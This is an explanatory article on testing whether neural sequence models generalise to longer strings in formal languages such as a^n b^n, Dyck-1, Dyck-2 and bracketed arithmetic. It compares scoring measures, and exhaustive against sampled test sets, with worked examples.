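# Testing whether neural sequence models generalise to longer strings: a^n b^n, Dyck and arithmetic languages with exhaustive test sets

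## What are these languages, and what does generalising to longer strings mean?

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by an exact rule. The strings need not mean anything. One of the simplest, a^n b^n, contains every string of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as `ab`, `aabb` and `aaabbb`. Linguists and computer scientists have studied formal languages since the 1950s, and neural network researchers use them to test networks. They train a network on short strings from one language, then check whether its behaviour on longer strings still fits the rule.

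### Grammars and the strings they generate

A grammar is a finite list of rewriting rules that generates a language. Two rules are enough for a^n b^n, and both rewrite the start symbol S:

S → aSb
S → ε (the empty string)

To derive `aaabbb`, apply the first rule three times and then the second:

S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aaaSbbb ⇒ aaabbb

Every use of the first rule adds one a on the left and one b on the right, so the number of a's always equals the number of b's. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove by induction that the grammar generates a^n b^n and nothing else. The grammar is context-free, meaning that each rule rewrites a single placeholder regardless of what surrounds it. Languages generated by such grammars are also called context-free.

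A probabilistic grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one placeholder add up to 1. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, use 0.7 for S → aSb and 0.3 for S → ε. The string a^n b^n then has probability 0.7^n × 0.3, so `aaabbb` has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.10. Strings with n ≥ 22 turn up about once in 2,500 draws, so a training set of a thousand sampled strings seldom reaches far past n = 20, and longer strings are left for testing.

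The table gives the five languages that matter most in what follows, with the kind of memory each one requires.

| Language | Rule | Valid | Invalid | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | n a's, then n b's | `ab`, `aaabbb` | `aab` | one counter |
| a^n b^n c^n | n a's, then n b's, then n c's | `abc`, `aabbcc` | `aabbc` | two counters |
| Dyck-1 | correctly nested brackets, one type | `()()`, `(()())` | `())(` | one counter |
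| Dyck-2 | correctly nested brackets, two types | `()[]`, `([])` | `([)]` | a stack |
| Arithmetic syntax | fully bracketed additions of 1's | `(1+1)`, `((1+1)+1)` | `(1+1+1)` | a stack |

Dyck-1 has the rules S → (S)S and S → ε, and Dyck-2 adds S → [S]S. The arithmetic grammar comes from *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025). The start rule is S → (E+E), and each E becomes either 1 or another (E+E). Every plus sign therefore has its own pair of brackets, so `(1+1+1)` is not in the language. No context-free grammar generates a^n b^n c^n, so researchers draw a value of n at random and write the string out.

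"Arithmetic" has three senses in this literature, and results for one do not carry over to another. Arithmetic syntax concerns only the form of expressions, so a network can handle `((1+1)+1)` perfectly without any representation of the number 3. The addition language a^n b^m c^(n+m), which Lan and colleagues include in their benchmark, encodes sums in unary: `aabccc` belongs to it because 2 + 1 = 3. One counter that goes up on every a and b and down on every c is enough, so this language is much closer to a^n b^n than its name suggests. Binary addition requires the network to output the digits of a sum (101 + 11 = 1000), and a carry can travel the whole length of the number. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) use binary addition as their arithmetic task in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

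### Counters and stacks

A counter is a memory that holds one whole number. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, allow a machine to add one to it, subtract one from it, reset it, or check whether it equals zero. Their machine for a^n b^n has one counter, which goes up on each a and down on each b, and a small fixed memory that records whether the b's have begun. It accepts a string that ends in the b phase with the counter at zero, and it rejects any string where an a follows a b. For a^n b^n c^n, a second counter goes up on each b and down on each c.

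Recognising Dyck-1 also takes only one counter, which adds one for each `(` and subtracts one for each `)`. A string is in the language if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but it is not in Dyck-1 because its count runs 1, 0, −1, 0, falling below zero at the third bracket.

This method fails with two bracket types. If we add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket, the total runs 1, 2, 1, 0 for both the crossed string `([)]` and the valid string `([])`, so no rule based on the total can accept one and reject the other. Separate counters for round and square brackets do not help either. In `([)]` the round count runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count runs 0, 1, 1, 0, so neither goes negative and both end at zero. Two such counters check a larger language, which Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019),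 in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, call a shuffle of two Dyck-1 languages. Crossed brackets are legal in the shuffle, but *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) points out that they are illegal in a Dyck language with any number of bracket types.

The missing information is which bracket opened last. A machine can track this with a stack, a memory where it can add an item on top, remove the top item, and read only the top item. Given `([)]`, the machine adds `(` and then `[` to the stack. When it reads `)`, it finds `[` on top and rejects the string.

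Adding more counters would only delay the failure to longer strings. Weiss and colleagues show this for palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions), and their argument carries over to Dyck-2. After eleven symbols, a machine with three internal states and two counters can be in at most 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 configurations, because each counter lies between −11 and 11. There are 2,048 ways to write eleven opening brackets of two types. At least two of these sequences must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, so it treats them alike from then on, although they need different closing brackets. Adding states or counters raises the number of configurations, but that number grows only as a power of the length, while the number of bracket sequences doubles with every symbol. The argument assumes one step of computation per symbol, as in the recurrent networks described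 below.

Arithmetic syntax needs a stack because the machine must remember, for every formula still open, whether it is reading the left or right half. After `((1+1)`, the next symbol must be a plus, because the inner formula is the left half of the outer one. After `(1+(1+1)`, it must be a closing bracket, because the inner formula is the right half.

Dyck-2 is especially important among these languages because of a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. They proved that any context-free language can be produced from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that fit some finite-state pattern and then relabelling the symbols. According to *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018), two bracket types are essentially enough for this, so a model that truly handles Dyck-2 has the main ability needed for every context-free language.

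### Predicting the next symbol

Most of these experiments do not ask the network for a yes or no. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and, at each step, outputs a probability for every symbol that might come next. Language models work the same way on text. The alphabet includes an end symbol that closes each string, and it does much of the work in the test. Partway through a^n b^n, after `aab`, the only legal continuation is b; after `aabb` it is the end symbol. A network that puts its probability on the end symbol at that moment, and not before, has in effect accepted `aabb` and rejected `aab`. (Researchers turn such predictions into scores in more than one way, and the choice affects the results.)

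In an a^n b^n string, the next symbol is uncertain until the first b. Under the grammar above, the correct output after `aaa` is a probability of 0.7 for another a and 0.3 for b. In a Dyck string, the next symbol is always uncertain, because a new bracket may open at any point.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 q(c_t)$$

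Here T is the number of predictions and q(c_t) is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came at step t. The result is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode the correct symbols with a code built from the network's predictions. For `aaabbb`, if the network's probabilities are exactly right, the code uses 0.51 bits for each a and 1.74 for the first b. The remaining b's and the end symbol are certain, so they take no bits. The total is 3.28 bits, or 0.47 per prediction.

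Cross-entropy therefore has a minimum above zero. With these rule probabilities, the lowest possible average over the whole language is 2.94 bits per string. Abudy and colleagues report the same value for a "golden" network, whose probabilities match those of the language exactly. Nobody can calculate this minimum for natural text.

### Three kinds of network

A recurrent network reads the string from left to right and carries a list of numbers, its state, from one symbol to the next. In the simplest version the new state is $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$, where $x_t$ encodes the current symbol and W, U and b are weights. Because tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, a growing count must fit ever more values into that range. Weiss and colleagues argue that at finite precision such a network cannot count without limit. Replacing tanh with ReLU, a function that leaves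 positive numbers unchanged, removes this obstacle.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an additional memory cell, updated by $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content the cell keeps and how much of the new content $g_t$ it adds. If both gates are 1 and $g_t$ is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of a small LSTM by hand this way in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, and it gives the right probabilities on a^n b^n for every n.

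Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, carry no state from symbol to symbol. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transformer turns each symbol into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step gives every position a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For next-symbol prediction, a mask hides all later positions. Attention can replace a counter. If it weights all symbols so far equally, it returns the fraction that are a's, and in a^n b^n that fraction reaches one half exactly when the string should end. One symbol earlier, the fraction is above one half by 1/(4n − 2). This gap is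 only 0.0025 at n = 100, and it shrinks as strings get longer.

### Length generalisation

Length generalisation is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in the training data. Varying length is useful because a large enough network can memorise the right answers for any finite set of strings, but those answers only cover strings up to some length, while a rule applies at every length. Altabaa and colleagues therefore define a task as a single finite description that applies at every size.

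The test depends on knowing the rule in advance. In a^n b^n, the next symbol after 5,000 a's and 4,999 b's must be b, just as it must be after `aab`. Cotterell and colleagues note that the true distribution behind any natural language, by contrast, is unknown. They also discuss sentences like "The cat the dog the mouse startled barked at likes to cuddle", which English grammar permits to any depth although speakers rarely nest more than three levels. If a network fails on a sentence with six levels, it is hard to say whether it has missed a rule of English or has matched English as people use it. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) add in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that skills in a natural corpus overlap and are hard to separate, so a researcher cannot easily tell which part of the training data produced which ability. An artificial language lets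 the researcher set the distribution, the nesting depth and the mix of skills directly.

A network can fail on longer strings because no setting of its weights implements the rule, or because such a setting exists but training did not find it. Altabaa and colleagues call the first a problem of expressivity and the second a problem of learnability. Most of the theory concerns expressivity. It shows that some transformer can solve a task, but leaves open whether training would produce that transformer.

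The hand-built network rules out the first reason for the LSTM on a^n b^n. Lan and colleagues, who built it, also trained LSTMs of the same size on strings with n up to 21, using 3,360 combinations of training settings. The best was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

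## How is a network's answer on a string scored?

A counter machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. A neural network only outputs numbers, so researchers need a convention for which outputs count as acceptance. Lan and colleagues found that earlier studies had chosen different conventions. Most treat a predicted end symbol as acceptance, but researchers must still decide how probable a symbol must be to count as predicted, and how many wrong steps a network can make and still pass.

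Five measures are in common use, and the strings `aaabbb` and `(())` show how they differ. A network makes seven predictions on `aaabbb`, one for each of its six symbols and one for the end symbol, and five on `(())`.

### Accuracy on the predictable steps

Deterministic accuracy counts only the steps where only one continuation is legal. The network gets such a step right if it ranks the correct symbol first. The string `aaabbb` has three of these steps: after `aaab` and `aaabb` the next symbol must be b, and after `aaabbb` the string must end. In general, a^n b^n has n of these steps. The string `(())` has none, so the measure is not useful for Dyck languages.

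Lan and colleagues allow a margin of error but warn that even a tiny one can let a useless network pass. Suppose a network predicts b at every step after the first b and never predicts the end symbol. It accepts no strings, but it makes only one mistake in the n predictable steps of a^n b^n, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/n. That is 67% on `aaabbb` and 99% at n = 100. If the pass mark is 99.5%, the network passes on every string with n of 200 or more.

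Pooling the steps of many strings makes the problem worse. Lan and colleagues describe their pass mark as 99.5% of all predictable steps, and one of their test sets runs from n = 21 to n = 10,020. On that set the b-only network would make 10,000 mistakes in about 50.2 million steps, scoring 99.98% while getting every string wrong. Lan and colleagues therefore also report results with a margin of zero, and several networks that pass at 99.5% fail with the zero margin. The stricter rule is fair to good networks, since a network only has to rank the correct symbol first, not give it a probability of 1.

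The score doesn't depend on the network's predictions while it reads the a's. A network could give the end symbol a probability of 0.6 after `aa`, and so accept a string with no b's, and still get a perfect score.

### Checking the set of legal symbols

Categorical accuracy is the share of all steps that the network gets right. The network gets a step right if it gives each legal next symbol a probability above a small margin, and every other symbol a probability at or below it. For `(())`, the legal symbols are `(` and the end symbol before the first bracket and after the last one, and `(` and `)` at the three steps in between. Lan and colleagues use a margin of 0.005, so a network that gives the end symbol a probability of 0.02 after `((` gets that step wrong. If it gets the other steps right, it scores four out of five.

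In deterministic accuracy, the margin is the share of steps that a network may get wrong, whereas in categorical accuracy it is a level of probability. Most networks need this margin because they compute probabilities with softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. A network that gave an illegal symbol a probability of 0.005 at every step would have a perfect score, but if it generated strings from its own predictions, it would produce an illegal symbol within 200 steps 63% of the time. The margin must also stay below the probability of the rarest legal symbol, or a network with exactly the right probabilities would fail.

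Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an older version of this idea, thresholded sets, when they tested LSTMs on a^n b^n in 2001. Their networks had a separate output for each symbol, and the outputs did not have to add up to 1. Every symbol whose output was above a threshold counted as a prediction. If the outputs after `((` are 0.8 for `(`, 0.9 for `)` and 0.1 for the end symbol, a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct set, `(` and `)`.

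These networks were also trained with the full set of legal next symbols as the target at each step, whereas a language model learns only from the symbol that actually came next. This target gives information about strings that may not be in the training data, so success is weaker evidence that a network can work out a rule from examples. The outputs also don't indicate how likely each legal symbol is.

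Altabaa and colleagues also score sets of legal symbols on Dyck strings, but they count a string as correct only if the set is right at every step. This removes the tolerance problem, although the scores can look harsh. A network that gets 99.9% of steps right, with errors falling at random, will get only about 60% of strings with 256 bracket pairs completely right.

A network can score about 25% on long Dyck-1 strings by giving one fixed sequence of legal sets for each length. This sequence is correct for every string that has one outer pair of brackets around everything else, because the count in such a string returns to zero only at the end. About a quarter of long Dyck-1 strings have this form. Altabaa and colleagues point out that some of their failing networks scored close to 25%.

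### Comparing cross-entropy with the optimum

A network can pass all these tests with the wrong probabilities. Suppose that, while reading the a's, it assigns probability 0.9 to another a and 0.1 to the alternative, where the grammar assigns 0.7 and 0.3, and that its probabilities are exactly right afterwards. Its deterministic and categorical accuracy are both perfect, but the strings it generates have an average n of 9, compared with 2.3 for the grammar's strings.

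Counting how often the network ranks the correct symbol first across all steps, predictable or not, does not solve this. Abudy and colleagues note that even a golden network, which has exactly the right probabilities, will sometimes rank the wrong symbol first. After `aaa` the best guess is another a, so a golden network ranks a first where `aaabbb` has its first b. In the Dyck-1 grammar of Lan and colleagues, a new bracket opens with probability 0.3 at every step, so a golden network ranks the correct symbol first at only three of the five steps of `(())`.

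Abudy and colleagues therefore compare the network's cross-entropy with the lowest possible value, which they calculate from the grammar:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{network's cross-entropy} - \text{optimum}}{\text{optimum}} \times 100\%$$

The network with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 needs 3.68 bits per string on average, 25% more than the optimum of 2.94. The baseline for a single string is the number of bits that a golden network needs, which is 5.02 for `(())`. The table compares four networks on `aaabbb`. Each has the correct probabilities apart from the flaw named.

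| Network | Deterministic accuracy | Categorical accuracy | Bits for the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 3/3 | 7/7 | 3.28 |
| Predicts only b after the first b | 2/3 | 6/7 | infinite |
| Puts 0.6 on the end symbol after every a | 3/3 | 4/7 | 7.25 |
| Gives another a 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 3/3 | 7/7 | 3.78 |

The value is infinite because the b-only network gives the correct end symbol zero probability, and an event with zero probability has no finite code length. To keep scores finite, Abudy and colleagues replace each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such mistake adds about 33 bits.

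Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness to strict accuracy, because mistakes on long strings barely change it. The average weights each string by its probability, and all the strings with n of 73 or more have a combined probability of about five in a trillion. A network that is right up to n = 72 and wrong on everything longer would score almost exactly the optimum. Abudy and colleagues report a milder case, in which an a^n b^n network they selected with a penalty on large weights gave zero probability to a correct symbol somewhere in the test set. Its score was infinite before the correction and 2.94 bits after it, which matches the optimum to two decimal places.

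### Training a network to answer yes or no

Another option is to train the network as a classifier that reads a whole string and then accepts or rejects it, so that `aaabbb` gets one answer instead of seven. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the right test of theoretical claims, because formal language theory is about recognisers, machines that decide whether a string belongs to a language, and next-symbol prediction is similar only in an informal sense. Their final layer turns the network's last internal vector into a probability of acceptance, and the network accepts the string if that probability is at least 1/2.

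A classifier needs invalid strings to learn from. Butoi and colleagues make them by two methods, used equally often. The first picks a length and fills it with random symbols. The second takes a valid string and inserts, replaces or deletes symbols at random. Most strings get only one or two edits, and each further edit is half as likely as the one before. They then check that the result is invalid, and try again if it is not.

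The choice of test strings can greatly affect the score. For a^n b^n, a classifier that never counts and only checks that no a follows a b would score nearly 100% on a test set with equal numbers of valid and random strings. It accepts every valid string, and it wrongly accepts only 20 of the roughly one million invalid strings of length 20.

A single edit to a long valid string is harder to detect. Deleting a symbol always leaves the order intact, inserting one does so about half the time, and replacing one almost never does. The classifier therefore accepts about half of the edited strings. The same network's score falls to 75% if all the invalid strings have one edit, and to 50% if they all have the right order and the wrong counts.

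Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, found this effect in trained recurrent networks. They trained on strings up to length 40, tested on lengths 41 to 500, and made three kinds of invalid string that differed in how closely they resembled valid ones. Accuracy fell markedly as the resemblance grew. They concluded that their LSTMs' counters tended to collapse, and that easy invalid strings hid this, creating an "illusion of generalization". Even a recurrent network left with its random starting weights did better than chance when they trained only a single-layer classifier on top of it.

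Butoi and colleagues also trained on strings up to length 40. Their long test set has 5,010 strings with lengths from 0 to 500, about ten for each length. One of their 18 languages is Dyck-(2,3), which has two bracket types and at most three levels of nesting. It is easier than full Dyck-2, because a stack that never holds more than three items has only 15 possible contents, and a machine with a fixed memory can keep track of those. The results were:

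| Network | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The means are over ten training runs with the training objective that did best on the test set. The best scores come from 40 runs in which the researchers also used strings up to length 80 to decide when to stop training. The simple recurrent network's 1.00 is rounded from 0.996, so it got about 20 of the 5,010 strings wrong.

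Simple rules that ignore nesting give a baseline for these figures. About half the strings are valid, so a network that always gives the same answer scores about 0.5. Valid Dyck strings always have an even length, so a rule that accepts every even-length string and rejects every odd one would get all the valid strings right and a little over half of the invalid ones, scoring roughly 0.75. If the rule also rejects any string in which a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the other type, it rejects nearly all the random strings and scores around 0.9. The transformer's mean of 0.70 is below the score for the length check alone, and its best score of 0.82 is below the score for the two checks combined.

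The failure was largely due to length. Trained with the objective that gave the 0.70 mean, the transformer that Butoi and colleagues selected correctly classified 99.4% of unseen strings up to length 40, but 60.4% of the long test set. Among invalid strings, it did worst on those one or two edits away from a valid string, although its training data contained many of these.

A network can score high on Cycle Navigation, another of their languages, without reliably following the moves in a string. Each string lists moves around a circle of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. The best networks of all three kinds scored 0.93. They struggled with strings in the right format that ended in the wrong digit, which are the ones that test whether the network has followed the moves.

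A yes-or-no answer also gives the network only one bit per string to learn from. Butoi and colleagues therefore tried adding a second training task, predicting either the next symbol, as in language modelling, or the full set of legal next symbols. This helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on the yes-or-no answer alone was most often best.

### Can a test do without invalid strings?

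Altabaa and colleagues avoid invalid strings because they think it is hard to design a set that rules out shortcuts and tests nesting. Instead, they ask the network for the legal next symbols. They argue that this still determines whether a string is in the language, because a string belongs exactly when every symbol in it, including the end symbol, is legal at its position.

The crossed string `([)]` is invalid because only an opening bracket or `]` can follow `([`, and the next symbol is `)`. The string `aab` fails only at the end symbol, where a^n b^n requires another `b`. Every invalid string has a first illegal symbol, and everything before that symbol is also the beginning of some valid string. A network that gives the right set of legal next symbols after every beginning of a valid string can therefore be used to reject every invalid string, even if none appeared in its training data.

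This answers the objection of Butoi and colleagues only for a network that makes no mistakes. Imperfect scores are still not comparable, because 90% on legal sets and 90% on yes-or-no questions measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other. Predicting legal symbols can also be the more demanding task. In the language of even-length binary palindromes, which Butoi and colleagues include, 0 and 1 are both legal at every step, so the network only has to work out when the end symbol is legal. This requires deciding after every symbol whether the string so far is a palindrome, while a classifier decides only once. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that having to list the legal symbols at every position explains why GPT-5 failed on their Dyck strings even with reasoning switched on.

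## Why test every string up to a length bound, and what does the bound leave out?

Every score also depends on which strings the test contains. Researchers can sample test strings at random or list every valid string within some range of lengths. A random sample from a probabilistic grammar consists mostly of common strings, which are short. Abudy and colleagues listed every string because a sample misses rare ones, and a network may fail badly on those.

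### What a random sample misses

Suppose a network handles a^n b^n correctly up to n = 30 and gets every longer string wrong. If test strings are sampled with a stopping probability of 0.3, a sample of 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing any string with n above 30. In the other 98% of cases, the network gets a perfect score.

An individual short string can also be rare if there are many strings of the same length. For example, if a new bracket opens with probability 1/3 at each step in Dyck-2, and both types are equally likely, each of the 1,344 valid ten-symbol strings has a probability of about 1 in 88,600. A sample of 1,000 strings will contain about 15 of them.

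Random sampling also makes the cross-entropy noisy. Even a golden network's average on 1,000 sampled a^n b^n strings typically differs from the true value of 2.94 bits by about 1.5%, because some samples contain more long strings than others. Some of the networks that Abudy and colleagues compare are within a fraction of a percent of the optimum, so this noise could hide the differences.

Their test sets therefore contain every string up to a length bound, and they weight each string by its true probability:

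$$\sum_{s \in T} p(s)\,\bigl(-\log_2 q(s)\bigr)$$

Here T is the test set, p(s) is the probability of the string s under the grammar, and q(s) is the product of the network's probabilities for each symbol of s and for the end symbol. As a random sample grows, its average would approach the same value plus the contribution of strings beyond the bound.

The bounds differ greatly between languages. For a^n b^n, the test set includes values of n up to 1,000 above the largest in training. The test sets stop at length 10 for both Dyck languages and at length 40 for arithmetic syntax.

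### Counting the strings

The bounds differ because the number of strings grows with length at different rates across the languages. The language a^n b^n has one string for each n. If the largest n in training is 20, the test set has 1,021 strings, from n = 0 (the empty string) to n = 1,020.

Five opening and five closing brackets can be arranged in 252 ways, but an arrangement is not a valid Dyck-1 string if the running count of opening minus closing brackets ever falls below zero. Flipping every bracket up to and including the first point where the count reaches −1 turns an invalid string into an arrangement of six opening and four closing brackets. There are 210 such arrangements, and each comes from exactly one invalid string, so 210 of the 252 strings are invalid and 42 are valid.

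The same argument works for any number of pairs n and gives the Catalan numbers:

$$C_n = \binom{2n}{n} - \binom{2n}{n-1} = \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}$$

A random arrangement of n opening and n closing brackets is a Dyck string with probability 1/(n + 1) (*An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics*, 2025), which is one in six for five pairs.

In Dyck-2, each pair can be round or square, so each Dyck-1 string with n pairs gives 2^n strings.

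| Pairs | Length | Dyck-1 strings | Dyck-2 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 224 |
| 5 | 10 | 42 | 1,344 |
| Total | | 65 | 1,619 |

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) give the same total of 1,619 for Dyck-2 in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*.

Catalan numbers also count the arithmetic formulas. A formula is either 1 or (E+E), just as a Dyck-1 string is either empty or (S)S, so each formula matches one bracket string: `((1+1)+1)` matches `(())`, and `(1+(1+1))` matches `()()`. A formula with k plus signs has k pairs of brackets and k + 1 ones, which makes 4k + 1 symbols. Nine plus signs take 37 symbols and ten take 41, so a bound of 40 allows one to nine:

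1 + 2 + 5 + 14 + 42 + 132 + 429 + 1,430 + 4,862 = 6,917

Raising the bound by a single symbol, to 41, would add 16,796 more formulas.

At large lengths, each extra pair of brackets multiplies the number of Dyck-1 strings by nearly 4 and the number of Dyck-2 strings by nearly 8. At length 200, Dyck-1 has about 9 × 10⁵⁶ strings and Dyck-2 about 10⁸⁷. The next table gives the largest length bound for which a test set of a given size can include every string.

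| Language | With 10,000 strings | With 1,000,000 strings |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 19,998 | 1,999,998 |
| Addition language | 278 | 2,824 |
| Arithmetic syntax | 37 | 49 |
| Dyck-1 | 18 | 24 |
| Dyck-2 | 10 | 16 |

A complete test set for a^n b^n can include long strings, but for the Dyck languages, testing a hundred times as many strings raises the length bound by only six symbols.

### Starting after the longest training string

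Lan and colleagues also list strings exhaustively in their benchmark, BLISS (Benchmark for Language Induction from Small Sets), but they start just after the longest training string. If that string is a^17 b^17, a test set of 2,000 strings runs from a^18 b^18 to a^2017 b^2017.

The training strings are a random sample with repetitions, so that their frequencies follow the grammar, although the method would also allow training on a complete list. A network trained on cross-entropy learns frequencies, and a list containing each string once has the wrong ones. If the list contained a^n b^n once for every n from 0 to 20, half of the strings with at least 19 a's would have exactly 19, and none would have more than 20. A network that learned those frequencies perfectly would learn that 20 is the maximum.

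The benchmark score is an index b, which is higher when a network learns from less data. The network trains on 1,000/b strings and must then pass on the next 1,000 × b, so an index of 10 means 100 training strings and 10,000 test strings. Lan and colleagues went no smaller than 100 training strings because the test set grows as the training set shrinks, and testing took too long. For a^n b^n, the 10,000 test strings contain about 100 million symbols. By comparison, the 65 Dyck-1 strings up to length 10 contain 572 symbols in total.

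The index counts strings, so the same index can mean different lengths in different languages. With 100 training strings, the largest n for a^n b^n was 20, and 10,000 test strings raised it to 10,020, about 500 times as large. In the addition language a^n b^m c^(n+m), the largest training values were n = 18 and m = 20, and the same number of test strings reached only a^120 b^120 c^240, about six times as large. This limit is consistent with a grid of 100 new values of n by 100 new values of m. Lan and colleagues describe their list as strictly ordered by n + m, but such a list would stop earlier, when n + m is about 146.

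For Dyck-1, an index of 2 barely tests longer strings. At the benchmark's opening probability of 0.3, a sample of 500 training strings almost always includes one of at least 18 symbols. Dyck-1 has 4,862 strings of length 18 and 16,796 of length 20, so the 2,000 test strings span about one new length and cover only part of it.

The first Dyck strings of a given length in *BLISS*, the repository that holds the data, are not typical of that length. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) sort strings of equal length lexicographically, and `(` comes before `)` in standard character order, so the deeply nested strings come first. The first 2,000 strings of length 20 all begin with at least four opening brackets, although only 22% of all Dyck strings of that length do.

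For each language, the repository's test file contains the first 15,000 strings. The Dyck-1 file ends partway through the strings of length 20. The repository also has a script for generating new training data, but a new sample of 500 Dyck-1 strings has a 95% chance of containing at least one longer than 20 symbols. A researcher who wants to test on the strings that come after the longest training string would then have to generate those too.

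A test set that starts after the longest training string also omits shorter strings that were not in the training set. A sample of 1,000 Dyck-2 strings from the benchmark's grammar contains about 12 of the 1,344 strings with ten symbols. The longest string in the sample is much longer than ten symbols, so the other 1,330 or so appear in neither the training set nor the test set. A network could get many of them wrong without lowering its score. The test sets of Abudy and colleagues would reveal those errors, but not any that appear only above length 10.

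### What lies beyond the bound

Abudy and colleagues train on Dyck strings of up to 200 symbols, twenty times the test's length bound. The test therefore checks whether a network handles every short string correctly, including those missing from its training sample, but not whether it generalises to strings longer than those it was trained on.

The bound looks generous if we consider only probability. With an opening probability of 1/3, a Dyck-1 string with n pairs has probability C_n × (1/3)^n × (2/3)^(n+1). The empty string alone has probability 2/3, and all strings up to length 10, including the empty one, have a total probability of 95.5%.

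The remaining 4.5% of strings are long, however, and long strings take more bits to encode. A golden network needs 0.58 bits for the empty string and 11.4 for a string with five pairs. Weighting each string by its probability gives these totals:

| Strings | Probability | Contribution to expected code length |
|---|---|---|
| Up to length 10 | 95.5% | 1.77 bits |
| Longer than 10 | 4.5% | 0.99 bits |
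| Whole language | 100% | 2.75 bits |

(The rounded contributions add up to slightly more than the total.) About 36% of the expected code length comes from strings longer than the bound, as do 44% of all the brackets the grammar generates.

The bound also limits nesting, because no balanced string of length 10 has more than five brackets open at once. For Dyck-2 that allows only 63 different stack contents, so a machine with fixed memory could get a perfect score.

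Bhattamishra and colleagues show that LSTMs can be much less accurate on long strings than on short ones. They trained LSTMs on 10,000 Dyck-2 strings with 2 to 50 symbols. One trained LSTM handled all 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of up to 10 symbols correctly. But on 1,000 random strings with 52 to 100 symbols, their five best LSTM configurations averaged 75%, counting a string as correct only if the network predicted the right set of legal symbols at every step.

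Tests at those lengths have to sample strings rather than cover them all. Altabaa and colleagues draw strings uniformly from all those with a fixed number of bracket pairs. Butoi and colleagues go up to length 500 with about ten strings per length. In either case, a perfect score supports only a statistical conclusion. If a network gets 1,000 strings right, drawn uniformly from those of one length, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of strings of that length. But Dyck-1 has about 2 × 10²⁷ strings of length 100, so the network could still fail on up to about 6 × 10²⁴ of them.

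Those failures could follow a pattern. In a random Dyck-1 string with 50 pairs, the deepest nesting is about 11 levels on average, although 50 levels are possible. A network that loses track at 40 levels would almost certainly pass the sampled test. Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling depth. Altabaa and colleagues ran versions with at most four levels, at most eight, and no limit. Bhattamishra and colleagues made separate test sets for increasing depths.

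The choice of sampling distribution does not always affect scores much. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested their networks on strings sampled from three grammars with different rule probabilities, including the one that generated the training data. On Dyck-2 strings up to length 50, the LSTMs scored 99.5%, 99.6% and 99.1%. However, all three test sets were random samples, so a type of string that is rare under all three grammars would have had little effect on any score.

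### How weighting hides long failures

Weighting strings by probability gives long ones almost no effect on the score, even when the test set includes them. Suppose the earlier network that is right up to n = 30 on a^n b^n gives zero probability to one correct symbol in every longer string, adding a penalty of 33 bits per string. Those strings have a combined probability of about 1 in 63,000, so the errors raise the score by 0.0005 bits, or about 0.02%.

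An unweighted count gives the opposite impression, since this network fails on 990 of the 1,021 strings (97%) in a test set that runs to n = 1,020. The two figures are compatible because the weighted score measures how well the network would encode strings drawn from the grammar, which almost never generates the long strings that make up most of the test set.

Abudy and colleagues trained one of their a^n b^n networks with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights). Its score is only 0.2% above the optimum, but they mark it for a zero-probability error.

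The 0.2% gap shows roughly where the errors are, because one such error on a^20 b^20 alone would raise the score by 0.27%, and an error on any shorter string would raise it by more. The network must therefore have failed only at n = 21 or above, and 21 is about the largest n in a sample of a thousand training strings. From the gap alone, a reader could easily mistake the network for one that had learned the rule with slightly inaccurate probabilities.

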